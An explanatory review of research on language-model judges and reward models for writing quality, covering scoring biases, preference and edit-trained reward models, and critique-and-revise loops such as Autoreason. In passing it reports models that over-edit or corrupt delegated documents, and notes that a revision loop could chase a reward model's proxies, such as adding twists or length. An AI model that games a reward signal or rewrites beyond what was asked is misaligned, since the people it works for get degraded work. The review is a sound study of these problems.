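Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in all five. Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The smallest shift was 19 points, between two versions of Opus. Someone who switched judges mid-project could easily mistake such a shift for a change in the writing. Sunkavalli had predicted that agreement with humans would stay the same when a new version scored more or less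 harshly, but it changed in four of the five comparisons.

The third problem is halo, the tendency for a general impression to influence separate marks. For example, a judge may mark up an essay's argument because its sentences are fluent. To measure this, Sunkavalli removed from the five competency marks what the essay's overall quality and the judge's harshness would predict. What remained of the marks was still correlated, at 0.26 on average. Halo may be one reason the happiness essay scored 10 in every category in the same round.

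It isn't clear that the judges show more halo than people do. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that they showed more than trained raters, but the two groups marked different essays with different rubrics. When both marked the same essays on the same traits, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

Sunkavalli tested a remedy for each problem:

- For harshness, people score a sample of essays, and a program shifts the judge's scores by the average difference. Ten essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167, and a hundred reduced it to 160. The rest is mostly disagreement about particular essays, which no constant shift can repair. With a hundred essays, Nova Lite wrongly failed 10% of essays instead of 56%, but it also wrongly passed 16%.
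- For version changes, the user rescores a fixed set of essays with each new version. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. The 19-point shift needed about a hundred.
- For halo, the judge marks each competency in a separate call. This roughly halved the leftover correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16.

Dev and colleagues found that splitting a rubric makes scores less accurate, but they measured something different from the study behind the last remedy. Separate calls help when a writer needs to know whether an essay's argument is weaker than its grammar. For choosing between whole drafts, one call with the whole rubric may be as good or better.

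A correction for a judge's leniency or harshness under one rubric may not work under another. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges' order from lenient to harsh stayed nearly the same, but rewording the English rubric changed it considerably.

### Position, length and familiar style

Judges often favour a text because it comes first, or because it comes second. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests how well models compare research proposals, found that swapping two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging both orders removes the advantage, but it can't recover the judgement the model would have made if order had no effect. In this test, the models most sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate, even after averaging.

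Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training a language model to be an assistant can strengthen its preference for either longer or shorter stories, depending on the model and the question. They studied two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Both families include copies of a model from successive stages of training, so the researchers could test the same model as a judge before and after it became an assistant. When the models were asked which story was more creative, training increased the preference for longer stories in both families. When they were asked which story was better, training strengthened Zephyr's preference for longer stories and OLMo-2's preference for shorter ones. The usual worry is that judges reward padding, but a correction that assumes they always prefer longer text would make some of them worse.

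Researchers have also found that judges favour their own writing, and some have traced this to predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges scored text higher than people did when the text was easy for the judge to predict, whoever had written it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is calculated from the probability a model gives each token in the text. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A bias towards predictable text could be especially harmful in a revision loop because it would reward the writer for phrases that any model might have produced.

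### Two studies of creativity and predictability

Tutone and colleagues took 100 short stories that people had posted on Reddit and had five AI models write another 100. Volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. Llama 3.3 70B then scored the stories on the same scales, in a separate call for each quality.

The volunteers barely distinguished the two groups. They rated the AI stories higher for authenticity and elaboration, and the other nine differences could have been chance. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven:

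| Quality | Volunteers: human stories | Volunteers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

For overall creativity, the gap between the two groups is about the same in the volunteers' scores as in the judge's. The judge's gap is statistically significant only because its scores hardly vary. The evidence of bias is stronger for fluency and novelty, where the judge's gap is several times larger.

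The 5.00 scores are a bigger problem for revision than the gaps. The judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality, value and three other qualities, so using it for best-of-n selection would mean choosing among AI drafts at random.

On the human-written stories, where scores did vary, the judge's rankings agreed only weakly with the volunteers'. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about two human ratings, so even an excellent judge would have scored well below 1. The volunteers' creativity ratings correlated with novelty, originality and surprise, whereas the judge's correlated mainly with elaboration and not at all with surprise.

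The volunteers may also have missed some of the differences the judge was responding to. About 91% of them were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro produced the Italian versions of the human stories, so volunteers who read those versions were reading AI-written prose.

Nik Khah and Bahreini asked where a preference for predictable writing might come from. Their models start as base models, which only continue text. To become assistants, they go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example answers, and then direct preference optimisation, in which they learn from pairs of better and worse answers. If this training makes a model write more predictably, it might also make it prefer predictable writing when it judges.

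Training made OLMo-2's stories 7% to 9% less surprising per token to an outside model, and Zephyr's 24% to 25% less surprising. The first stage of training reduced the perplexity of Zephyr's stories from about 8 to about 5.

Training hardly changed how the models judged stories. Each model compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. When the models were asked which story was better, training did not raise any model's preference for the more predictable one by as much as a percentage point. This estimate is uncertain because there were only ten story prompts, and the true increase could be around 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

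Training made the judges worse at assessing creativity in one test. Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words had been randomly shuffled. Asked which was *better*, every judge chose the real story at least 88% of the time. Asked which was *more creative*, the base models still did well, but every trained judge failed. One of them, a Zephyr model, chose the shuffled version 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it interpreted "creative" as "unusual". Anyone who uses a judge can run the same check in a few minutes.

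These two studies conflict over the explanation more than over the findings. Tutone and colleagues found that one finished assistant model, Llama 3.3, scored AI stories above human ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much training changed a preference, using only AI stories and much smaller models. Llama 3.3 could have acquired its preference before its assistant training, or it could be responding to polish and completeness, which tend to accompany predictability in AI stories. Tutone and colleagues suggest that judges favour text that resembles their own learned patterns, and the OLMo-2 and Zephyr results make it less likely that assistant training instils this preference.

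A preference for predictable text can be correct. Nik Khah and Bahreini could not reliably produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but were equally good. Raising the temperature made Zephyr's stories less predictable but also less coherent. In one, a map shows a river that has not existed for centuries, and a character then asks why the river is missing from the map. The researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which and preferred the more predictable story in six, so a judge that favored predictable text would have agreed with them on most pairs.

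### Refining a rubric against human scores

Harada and colleagues automated something like the training that human essay raters go through:

1. The judge scores ten essays with the current rubric and gives a rationale for each score.
2. The same model gets its rationales and scores together with the human scores, and writes a new rubric to reduce the differences.
3. The judge scores 100 other essays with the new rubric. If its kappa with the human scores is higher than before, the new rubric replaces the old one.
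4. After ten rounds, the best rubric goes to a final test on essays that played no part in the process.

The method worked even when it started from a one-line rubric that only asked for a rating from 1 to 6 based on the response's content. On one set of American school essays, refinement raised kappa from 0.17 to 0.48 with this rubric and from 0.26 to 0.46 with the official scoring guide. On a second set, essays by learners of English, kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.64 with the one-line rubric but fell from 0.58 to 0.56 with the official guide. Refinement helped four of five models on the first set and two of five on the second.

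The new rubrics contain many explicit rules. Under one of them, an essay gets a 5 if it gives three or more reasons and develops most of them beyond a basic statement, even if the language is weak. This rule seems to correct for harshness as much as it describes quality better. Sunkavalli tested eleven judges on the same set of school essays, and all of them scored the essays lower than the trained raters did, by 9% to 42% of the scale. Kappa penalises harshness, so adding a point to every score might have produced some of the improvement, but Harada and colleagues did not try this.

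The human scores seem to matter more than the automatic rewriting of prompts. Dev and colleagues also tried to optimise their judges' prompts automatically, but they used examples that one model had written and another had scored. The resulting prompts did worse than the original rubric. Other researchers derive rubrics from expert prose instead of scores.

A refined rubric works only as well as its sample matches the texts it will judge. Students wrote these essays without seeing the rule about three reasons, but a writer in a revision loop can see it and add a third reason whether or not the essay needs one.

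### Whether stronger models judge better

TASTE, which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026, gives some reason to doubt that models' quick progress at other tasks will also make them good judges of writing. It tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. That is different from judging prose, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other. But in both tasks, the only answer key is the opinions of experienced people.

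Ten researchers rated proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. At first they agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched these verdicts about 77% of the time.

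The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the verdicts, and the worst matched 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models available at the time, scored close to chance.

With 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. It could still easily have detected a model that judged as well as the researchers, but none judged that well.

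Baig and colleagues found that only Fable 5 improved in both formats when allowed to reason for longer. Between its lowest and highest effort settings, it rose from 48% to 60% in one format and from 46% to 58% in the other, in which it scored each proposal separately.

In some pairs, both proposals were written in response to the same question, and the rubric asked raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. The models received this rubric but still gave the question too much weight, an error that looks similar to one seen in revision loops. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points, although there were only 18 of them.

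Sunkavalli's audit offers a little evidence about prose. The two most expensive judges, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, had the highest correlations with the human scores, at 0.55 and 0.56. Two cheap Llama models had the highest kappa, because their scores were closer to the human scale. Sonnet 4.6 had a higher correlation than Sonnet 4.5 (0.53 against 0.51) but a lower kappa (0.25 against 0.36). It put the essays in a slightly better order but marked them much more harshly.

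## Reward models trained on preferences and edits

A prompted judge applies the preferences it acquired in its general training. A reward model is trained on pairs of texts, one preferred to the other, until it usually ranks the preferred text higher. For writing, researchers have taken these preferences from forum votes, trained annotators, other language models and professional editors. A model that does well on one of these sources can perform at chance level on another.

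### Learning from a pair

Most reward models build on the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model produces the logarithm of a text's strength, a score r, so the chance that one text beats another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training minimises the pairwise loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

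The loss is close to 0 when the model scores the preferred text far above the other, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and larger when it scores the preferred text lower.

A very simple reward model might score a story on only two features, whether it has a twist (1 or 0) and its length in thousands of words. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, which starts at 0, and adds the results. In the first training pair, the preferred story has a twist and 800 words, and the other has no twist and 500 words. Both stories score 0, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred.

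Training then changes each weight by the product of the learning rate, the probability the model gave to the wrong result, and the difference between the two stories on that feature. With a learning rate of 1, the weight for a twist rises by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the weight for length rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The preferred story now scores 0.62 and the other 0.075, so the model gives the preferred story a 63% chance, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.46. Training on the same pair again would change the weights less, because the model now gives the wrong result a lower probability.

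Readers may have liked the story only for its twist, but the update rewarded length as well. Other pairs will correct this if shorter stories win as often as longer ones, but if longer stories usually win, the model will keep scoring them higher for their length.

Real reward models work from the text itself rather than a list of features. In *LitBench* (2026), Fein, Russo and colleagues took a language model, added a layer that turns its internal representation of a text into one number, and trained all the weights with this loss. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change it. A model trained this way can rank drafts, but the training doesn't set a score that counts as good enough.

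### Scores and written verdicts

A scalar reward model outputs only a number, while a generative reward model writes its verdict in words. The simplest generative models read two texts and write "A" or "B", and others write a critique first. Scalar models need less computation to choose among many drafts because they score each draft only once, but they don't produce comments that the writer can use to revise.

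A critique may be wrong even when the verdict is right. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually train these models by rewarding the correct verdict. With only two possible verdicts, a model that guesses is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique came before the guess. The same method is safer for hard mathematics problems, because a wrong proof rarely reaches the right answer.

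To reward the critique as well, Li and colleagues used 12,000 pairs with critiques by people and 48,000 pairs with only a verdict. They trained a second model to list the points a good critique of each pair should cover and to check the reward model's critique against the list. If m points are correct, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique earns

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with three points correct, one missing and one wrong earns 6/9, or 0.67. Leaving out the wrong point would have raised this to 0.75, because the formula penalises a wrong point more than a missing one. A critique earns nothing if the verdict is wrong, because otherwise the model could collect rewards for good critiques without learning to reach the right verdict. This training improved accuracy on all seven tests that Li and colleagues used, two of which were for creative writing.

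### Votes from a story forum

Forum votes are plentiful, and Spangher and colleagues found that they reflect preferences that rubrics tend to miss. LitBench uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories.

Raw vote counts are a poor guide to quality because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore paired two stories only if the one with more votes had been posted later. They also required at least 10 votes for each story and a gap of at least 25% between their vote counts. The longer story still had more votes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent pairs for testing.

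The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times levelled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with that rule but without the length balancing, reached 70% and usually chose the longer story.

With the filtered data, the best scalar model and the best generative model both picked the story with more votes 78% of the time. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73% of the time, though it dates from early 2025 and newer models might do better. Training the generative models to explain their choice first lowered their accuracy to 72%. They learned to explain from GPT-4.1, which was only 70% accurate as a judge, so the drop may have come from those explanations rather than from reasoning in general.

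All these stories were written by people, whereas a revision loop has to judge AI drafts. To test the scalar model on AI writing, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Then 46 paid readers compared the stories that the model scored highest and lowest in each set of 64. They chose the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. General readers often disagree with each other, so even a very good model would have fallen well short of 100%. But the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, so this result gives little reason to trust the model to choose between two similar drafts.

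### Pairs matched for length and correctness

A reward model can score well by spotting mistakes. WritingPreferenceBench, the set of 1,800 English and Chinese pairs from *Beyond Correctness*, is meant to prevent this. Its texts come from 20 language models. An automatic screen discarded about 15% of them because they contained serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the prompt. A later check removed pairs whose texts differed greatly in length.

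The length matching seems to have been loose. Among the English pairs, the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for preferred texts and 593 for rejected ones. Those figures couldn't differ so much if each text were close in length to its partner.

Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, where guessing would get 50%. The highest score was 81.8%, from a generative model that reasons before it chooses. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging subjective quality probably requires such reasoning, but the evidence is weaker than the gap suggests:

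- The 52.7% is an average over four models and two languages, while the 81.8% is one model's result in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the three generative models averaged about 65% over both languages.
- The best scalar model scored 62.6% in English, and the second-best generative model scored 62.5%.
- The scalar models were built for other purposes, and one of them was designed for mathematics. The scalar model that Fein and colleagues trained on stories did as well as their generative one.
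- Reasoning gave prompted judges no consistent advantage. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 68.7%.

The results may also contain an error. Two scalar models from different developers have the same English accuracy, to a tenth of a percentage point, in seven of the eight genres. The most likely explanation is a copying mistake, which would affect the 52.7% average.

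*Beyond Correctness* also reports that accuracy varies widely between genres. One model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 pairs and that this model got two of them right.

### One story out of four

In StoryRMB, the test from *StoryAlign*, a model has to pick the best of four stories written for the same premise. The test has 1,133 sets of four, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Four language models ranked the stories, and people checked the result or did the ranking themselves when the models strongly disagreed. In some sets, a person wrote the best story.

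GPT-4o did best among existing models, with 66.3%. The researchers then trained their own scalar models, called StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs:

| How they made the pairs | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| A story with more readers against a similar story with fewer | 6,000 |
| A human story against an AI rewrite designed to damage it | 30,000 |
| An AI continuation written with access to the human one against an AI continuation written without it | 10,000 |
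| Two AI stories, with another AI picking the winner | The rest, about 54,000 |

For the second and third kinds, the researchers assumed which text was better and checked the assumption on 20 examples of each. StoryReward scored 75.0% when built on Qwen3-8B but 61.4%, below GPT-4o, when built on Llama 3.1, so the training data alone doesn't explain the higher score.

Language models helped choose the winners in both the training data and the test, so part of the 75% may come from learning preferences those models share. In a better test of usefulness from the same paper, Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked each set of 16 without help from a model. When StoryReward and another reward model each picked a story from a set, people had ranked StoryReward's pick lower in fewer than 30% of cases.

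### Professional edits of AI drafts

The two texts in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways, and both may be bad, whereas an edited draft differs from the original only where someone thought it needed work. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) presents LAMP, a corpus of such edited drafts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction, about 200 words each. Eighteen writers trained in creative writing, most of them MFA students or graduates, then made 8,035 edits to these paragraphs.

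For each edit, the writer marked a passage, changed it and chose one of seven labels. The most common were awkward word choice (28% of edits), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and cliché (17%). The others were purple prose, lack of specific detail and inconsistent tense. The models' prompts had included instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. They agreed moderately on which passages were bad but much less on why. The copy-editors who marked up slop showed the same pattern. In one paragraph, all three writers objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One cut it, another changed it to "The numbers stared back", and the third described the numbers as "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height".

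Other writers judged that the edits improved the paragraphs. Twelve of the 18 writers ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs, none of which they had worked on. They put the professionally edited version first 65% of the time and the untouched draft last 60% of the time. A version edited by a language model usually came between them. The model's edits ranked no better when a professional had marked the weak passages for it, so its difficulty was in rewriting them.

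Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained the Writing Quality Reward Models on an enlarged version of LAMP. They had 1,000 training pairs, a small fraction of what LitBench or StoryReward used. Editors had also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing it. They used the scale very differently (one editor's median score for the unedited drafts was 7 and another's was 2), so the researchers adjusted for each editor's average and spread.

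The best model was trained both to pick the edited paragraph and to predict the scores, so its scores are on a meaningful scale, unlike the LitBench model's. It is built on ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that reads text but doesn't generate it. It did better than versions built on Llama 3.1 70B, which write out their answers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested it on 4,729 pairs from five sources, which they call the Writing Quality Benchmark. Fein and colleagues ran their vote-trained model on the same sources, so the two can be compared directly. Guessing would get 50% on each:

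| Source of pairs | Trained on votes | Trained on edits | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published authors against AI imitations | 50.2% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| *New Yorker* stories and AI stories, ranked by experts | 47.2% | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions, ranked by writers | 47.8% | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Published authors against MFA students imitating them | 66.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% |
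| Chatbot answers, chosen by website visitors | 53.8% | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The vote-trained model did no better than chance in the third row, the task closest to revision. The edit-trained model also did no better than chance when predicting what website visitors liked.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report 74.3% overall for the edit-trained model, the plain average of its five results. Counting every pair equally lowers this to 70%, because the website visitors supplied the most pairs. The first row also raises the average a great deal, because the published author always counts as better in its pairs, so a program that only detects AI text gets every one right.

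### Choosing among twenty edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues also used their reward model to select edited drafts. They started with 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They had trained further versions of the same two models on the LAMP edits to list weak passages, rewrite each one and insert the new wording. These versions produced 20 edited candidates for each draft. The reward model scored the candidates, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the original.

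Nine professional writers then ranked sets of three texts: the original draft, the highest-scoring candidate and one of the remaining candidates, picked at random. Three writers ranked each set. The highest-scoring candidate had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the original 2.26. A typical edited version was only slightly better than the original, so most of the improvement came from choosing well among the edits.

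The writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of pairs, and agreement was much higher when the two scores were further apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

A revision loop therefore can't rely on small differences in score. When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the professional edits in LAMP one at a time, each edit raised the median score by about 0.2, which is well within the range where writers barely agreed with the model. A loop that accepts every rewrite with a slightly higher score would be responding mostly to noise. Choosing the best of 20 at least allows for larger differences.

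The writers who judged the results came from the same kind of MFA programmes as the editors who supplied the training data. The experiment shows that the model learned some preferences these writers and editors share, but it didn't test whether general readers would also prefer the selected texts.

### Why the accuracies are not comparable

Each of the four efforts has a headline figure between about 74% and 82%, but the figures measure different things:

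| Test | Items | Guessing | What decided the winner | Best result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 2,480 pairs | 50% | Reddit votes | 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 1,800 pairs | 50% | Trained annotators | 81.8%, English only |
| StoryRMB | 1,133 sets of four | 25% | Language models, with human checks | 75.0% |
| Writing Quality Benchmark | 4,729 pairs | 50% | Experts, website visitors or authorship | 74.3% |

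Picking the best of four stories is harder than picking the better of two. The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough conversion between the two tasks if the three rejected stories are equally strong. A model that finds the best of four 75% of the time behaves as if that story had a strength of 9 and each of the others had a strength of 1. It would then pick the better story in 90% of pairs. LitBench's 78% on pairs corresponds to about 54% on sets of four.

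The conversion can't adjust for traits the winning texts share. In 225 of the StoryRMB sets, the best story stood out mainly for its fluency. WritingPreferenceBench removed many such differences before anyone judged the texts. LitBench balanced length across its pairs but kept badly written stories if enough people had voted for them.

Similar reward models can score very differently on different tests. An 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork gets 93% on RewardBench, a general test for judges of chatbot answers. Versions of it get 60.5% on the Writing Quality Benchmark, about 53% on WritingPreferenceBench and 31.0% on StoryRMB. The edit-trained model gets 74.3% on its own benchmark but 24.0% on StoryRMB, slightly worse than guessing. It learned from single paragraphs, which may partly explain the low score. These figures don't measure how useful a model would be for training a writer.

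### What the labels teach by accident

A reward model trained on votes learns to predict popularity. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that jokes, posting time and an author's reputation all affect votes on Reddit, and their filters correct for only some of these effects. When they read 50 of the pairs, they found that winning stories often had a surprise, a punchline or clever wordplay. A revision loop using this model might therefore add a twist to a story that was better without one.

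A model trained on votes can also learn a feature that merely accompanies what readers like. In a separate analysis of LitBench, sustained first-person narration counted against a story more than any other feature the researchers list. Spangher and colleagues give first-person language as an example of a misleading clue, because it may only indicate that a story belongs to a genre the forum favours or dislikes.

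Pooling votes also hides differences between voters. *SlopBench* (2026) cites work by Garbacea and colleagues on 115 people who voted on chatbot answers. On average, a person's ranking had a correlation of only 0.04 with the ranking from everyone's votes. This probably overstates the disagreement, since one person's votes give a noisy ranking and a different method of calculation raised the correlation to 0.43.

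These limits are easy to forget once someone uses the model for another purpose. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to predict Reddit votes on LitBench and then uses it to measure creativity. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also uses a vote-trained model, as its reference standard, but is more cautious and notes that agreement with that model wouldn't establish quality as human readers judge it.

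A reward model trained on language models' verdicts learns the preferences those models share. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a story reward model whose training pairs come largely from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the models mostly agreed. This removes random errors but keeps any mistake that all the models make, such as favoring polished AI prose.

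Training a reward model on the assumption that human writing is better teaches it to recognise human writing. That helps little in a revision loop, where an AI writes every candidate, and the model could reward a draft for superficial signs of a human author. An author's reputation can influence the training scores in the same way. For a later version of their model, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, giving each a 10, and 80 by published MFA students, giving each a 7.5. The new model scored award-winning authors well above AI models, but nobody had judged whether each of the 100 paragraphs deserved its 10.

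A reward model trained on edits learns the editors' habits. Five of the 18 writers edited 598 of the original 1,057 LAMP paragraphs, or 57%. The writers cut passages more than twice as often as they added them, so a model could learn to prefer shorter text. They also worked on one paragraph at a time, so they couldn't fix a dull plot or a weak ending.

One of those five, a magazine editor, told the researchers that the drafts used "seem to" far too often and that a plain verb is better unless there is real doubt. If that editor cut the phrase consistently, a reward model could learn to penalize it everywhere, including in a story whose narrator isn't sure what happened.

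## How repeated rewriting is run and stopped

The results of repeated rewriting depend on the instructions and rules around the judge as well as on the judge itself. Even a judge that usually picks the better text can lead to worse text if it has to find faults in every round or if the rules provide no way to keep the old version.

### Critique and revise

The basic procedure comes from Self-Refine, the 2023 method in which Madaan and colleagues had a single model write, criticise and rewrite:

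1. The model writes a first draft.
2. The same model receives the task and the draft, and writes feedback.
3. A program ends the loop if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score, or if the loop has reached its limit of four rounds.
4. Otherwise the model writes a new draft, and the loop returns to step 2.

Revision worked well when the first draft had left something out. One task was to write a sentence that included 20 to 30 given concepts. The average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds, with each round adding about half as much as the one before. In mathematics, revision barely raised GPT-4's score, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critic often failed to detect wrong answers. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good.

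Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 cases in which revising code or mathematics had failed. The feedback pointed to the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed the wrong fix in 61%. The writer mishandled good feedback in only 6%. Results from *RefineBench* (2025), a test with 1,000 problems from 11 fields, fit this pattern. Most models gained little from five rounds of revising on their own but a lot from outside feedback. Prose may be different. In the LAMP study, a language model's edits usually improved AI drafts, but the edits ranked no better when professional writers had marked the weak passages than when the model found them itself.

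### Invented faults, added text and needless edits

*Autoreason* (SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT, 2026) blames three habits for why texts get worse under repeated revision: critics invent faults because they are prompted to find them, each pass adds material, and writers almost never leave a text unchanged. Other research supports parts of this, but none of the habits is universal.

A critic required to find problems will usually list some, and the judge in the happiness essay experiment was told to make suggestions even when an essay was good. The best evidence that unneeded revision does harm comes from a task of guessing ratings rather than revising prose. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked people and five language models to guess the rating that went with a film review, then let them reconsider. All five models' guesses got worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's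 average squared error rose from 1.59 to 2.06, while the people's fell from 2.43 to 2.00. The models changed their answers more often than people did, and their changes hurt about as often as they helped. But the mathematics critics in Self-Refine had the opposite problem and approved nearly everything, so the task and the prompt seem to matter more than any general tendency to criticise.

Models tend to suggest adding material. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025) asked three models how to improve 22 documents. The models' most common verbs included "add", "include" and "create", whereas human editors, who worked on five of the documents, often wanted to "remove", "rewrite" or "replace". In *Autoreason*, a critique-and-revise loop expanded a sales pitch to 932 words despite a 500-word limit. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, instead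 cut its pitch from 345 words to 102 over 15 passes of harsh criticism.

Some newer models often leave a text alone when asked to revise it. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. At the default temperature, it returned 94% of the abstracts unchanged at least once. It sometimes resumed editing after that, and it still altered 44% of them in the last round, but by then it was changing only about half a percent of the text on average. The prompt told it to preserve every claim, method, result and number, which left less to rewrite than an instruction to fix all weaknesses would have.

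Models also differ greatly in how readily they stop revising. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models revise their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and declare when they had finished. Two Claude models declared that they had finished in all nine of their runs, but GPT-4o did in only one of nine. Instructions can also limit excessive rewriting. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that models repairing a nearly correct program often rewrote much more than necessary, and that telling them to preserve the original reduced this.

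An unnecessary rewrite can also damage parts of the text that nobody meant to change. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. The documents came from 52 fields, including crystallography and music notation, so the figure may not apply to essays.

### One pass of Autoreason

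Autoreason tries to control all three habits by making each revision compete with the text it would replace. One of its test documents was a go-to-market strategy, a plan for selling a new product. Each pass has five steps:

1. A critic reads the current text, A, and lists its problems without suggesting fixes.
2. A writer receives the task, A and the list, and produces a revision, B. It must say which problem each change fixes and make no other changes.
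3. A third model call receives A and B under random labels and combines their strongest parts into a synthesis, AB.
4. Three judges rank A, B and AB, which they see in random order and under random labels. Each judge gives 3 points to the best text, 2 to the next and 1 to the worst.
5. The text with the most points becomes the new A. If the old A ties for the most points, it stays.

Every step is a separate call to the model that doesn't include the earlier steps, so the judges aren't shown which text is the old one or what the critic's objections were. The loop stops once the old text, A, has won two passes in a row.

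This way of adding up rankings, called a Borda count, can keep A even when most of the judges prefer a revision:

| | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | AB | A | B |
| Judge 2 | AB | A | B |
| Judge 3 | A | B | AB |

A and AB get 7 points each, and B gets 4. Two of the three judges prefer AB to A, but the third ranks AB last, so the vote is tied and A stays. If A also wins the next pass, the loop ends. If B or AB wins, that text becomes the new A and needs two wins of its own.

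A can win twice in a row by chance, so two wins don't prove that the text is hard to improve. If the three judges ranked the texts at random, A would win or tie for first in 86 of the 216 combinations, or 40%, and the loop would stop after about nine passes on average. Across the five main runs, the real judges kept A in only 24 of 91 passes, or 26%, so they chose a new version more often than random ranking would. The new versions may have been better, or the judges may just have liked the added detail and length.

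### Autoreason against simpler loops

SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT compared Autoreason with four simpler loops on five tasks: the go-to-market strategy, a notification system design, a remote-work policy, a plan for positioning a product against its competitors, and an incident response plan. Most of these are business documents, and none are stories or personal essays. The writer was Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Autoreason ran until A had won twice in a row, while the other loops started from the same drafts and ran for 15 passes. Seven judges then ranked the five results for each task, giving 5 points for first place and 1 for last, so the highest possible score was 35.

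| Method | Instruction to the writer | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Autoreason | Revise and combine, subject to the vote | 27.8 |
| Critique and revise | List weaknesses, then address each one | 22.4 |
| Harsh critic | Rewrite, fixing all weaknesses | 22.0 |
| Conservative | Make minimal improvements and add no sections | 17.6 |
| Improve this | "Improve this document" | 12.2 |

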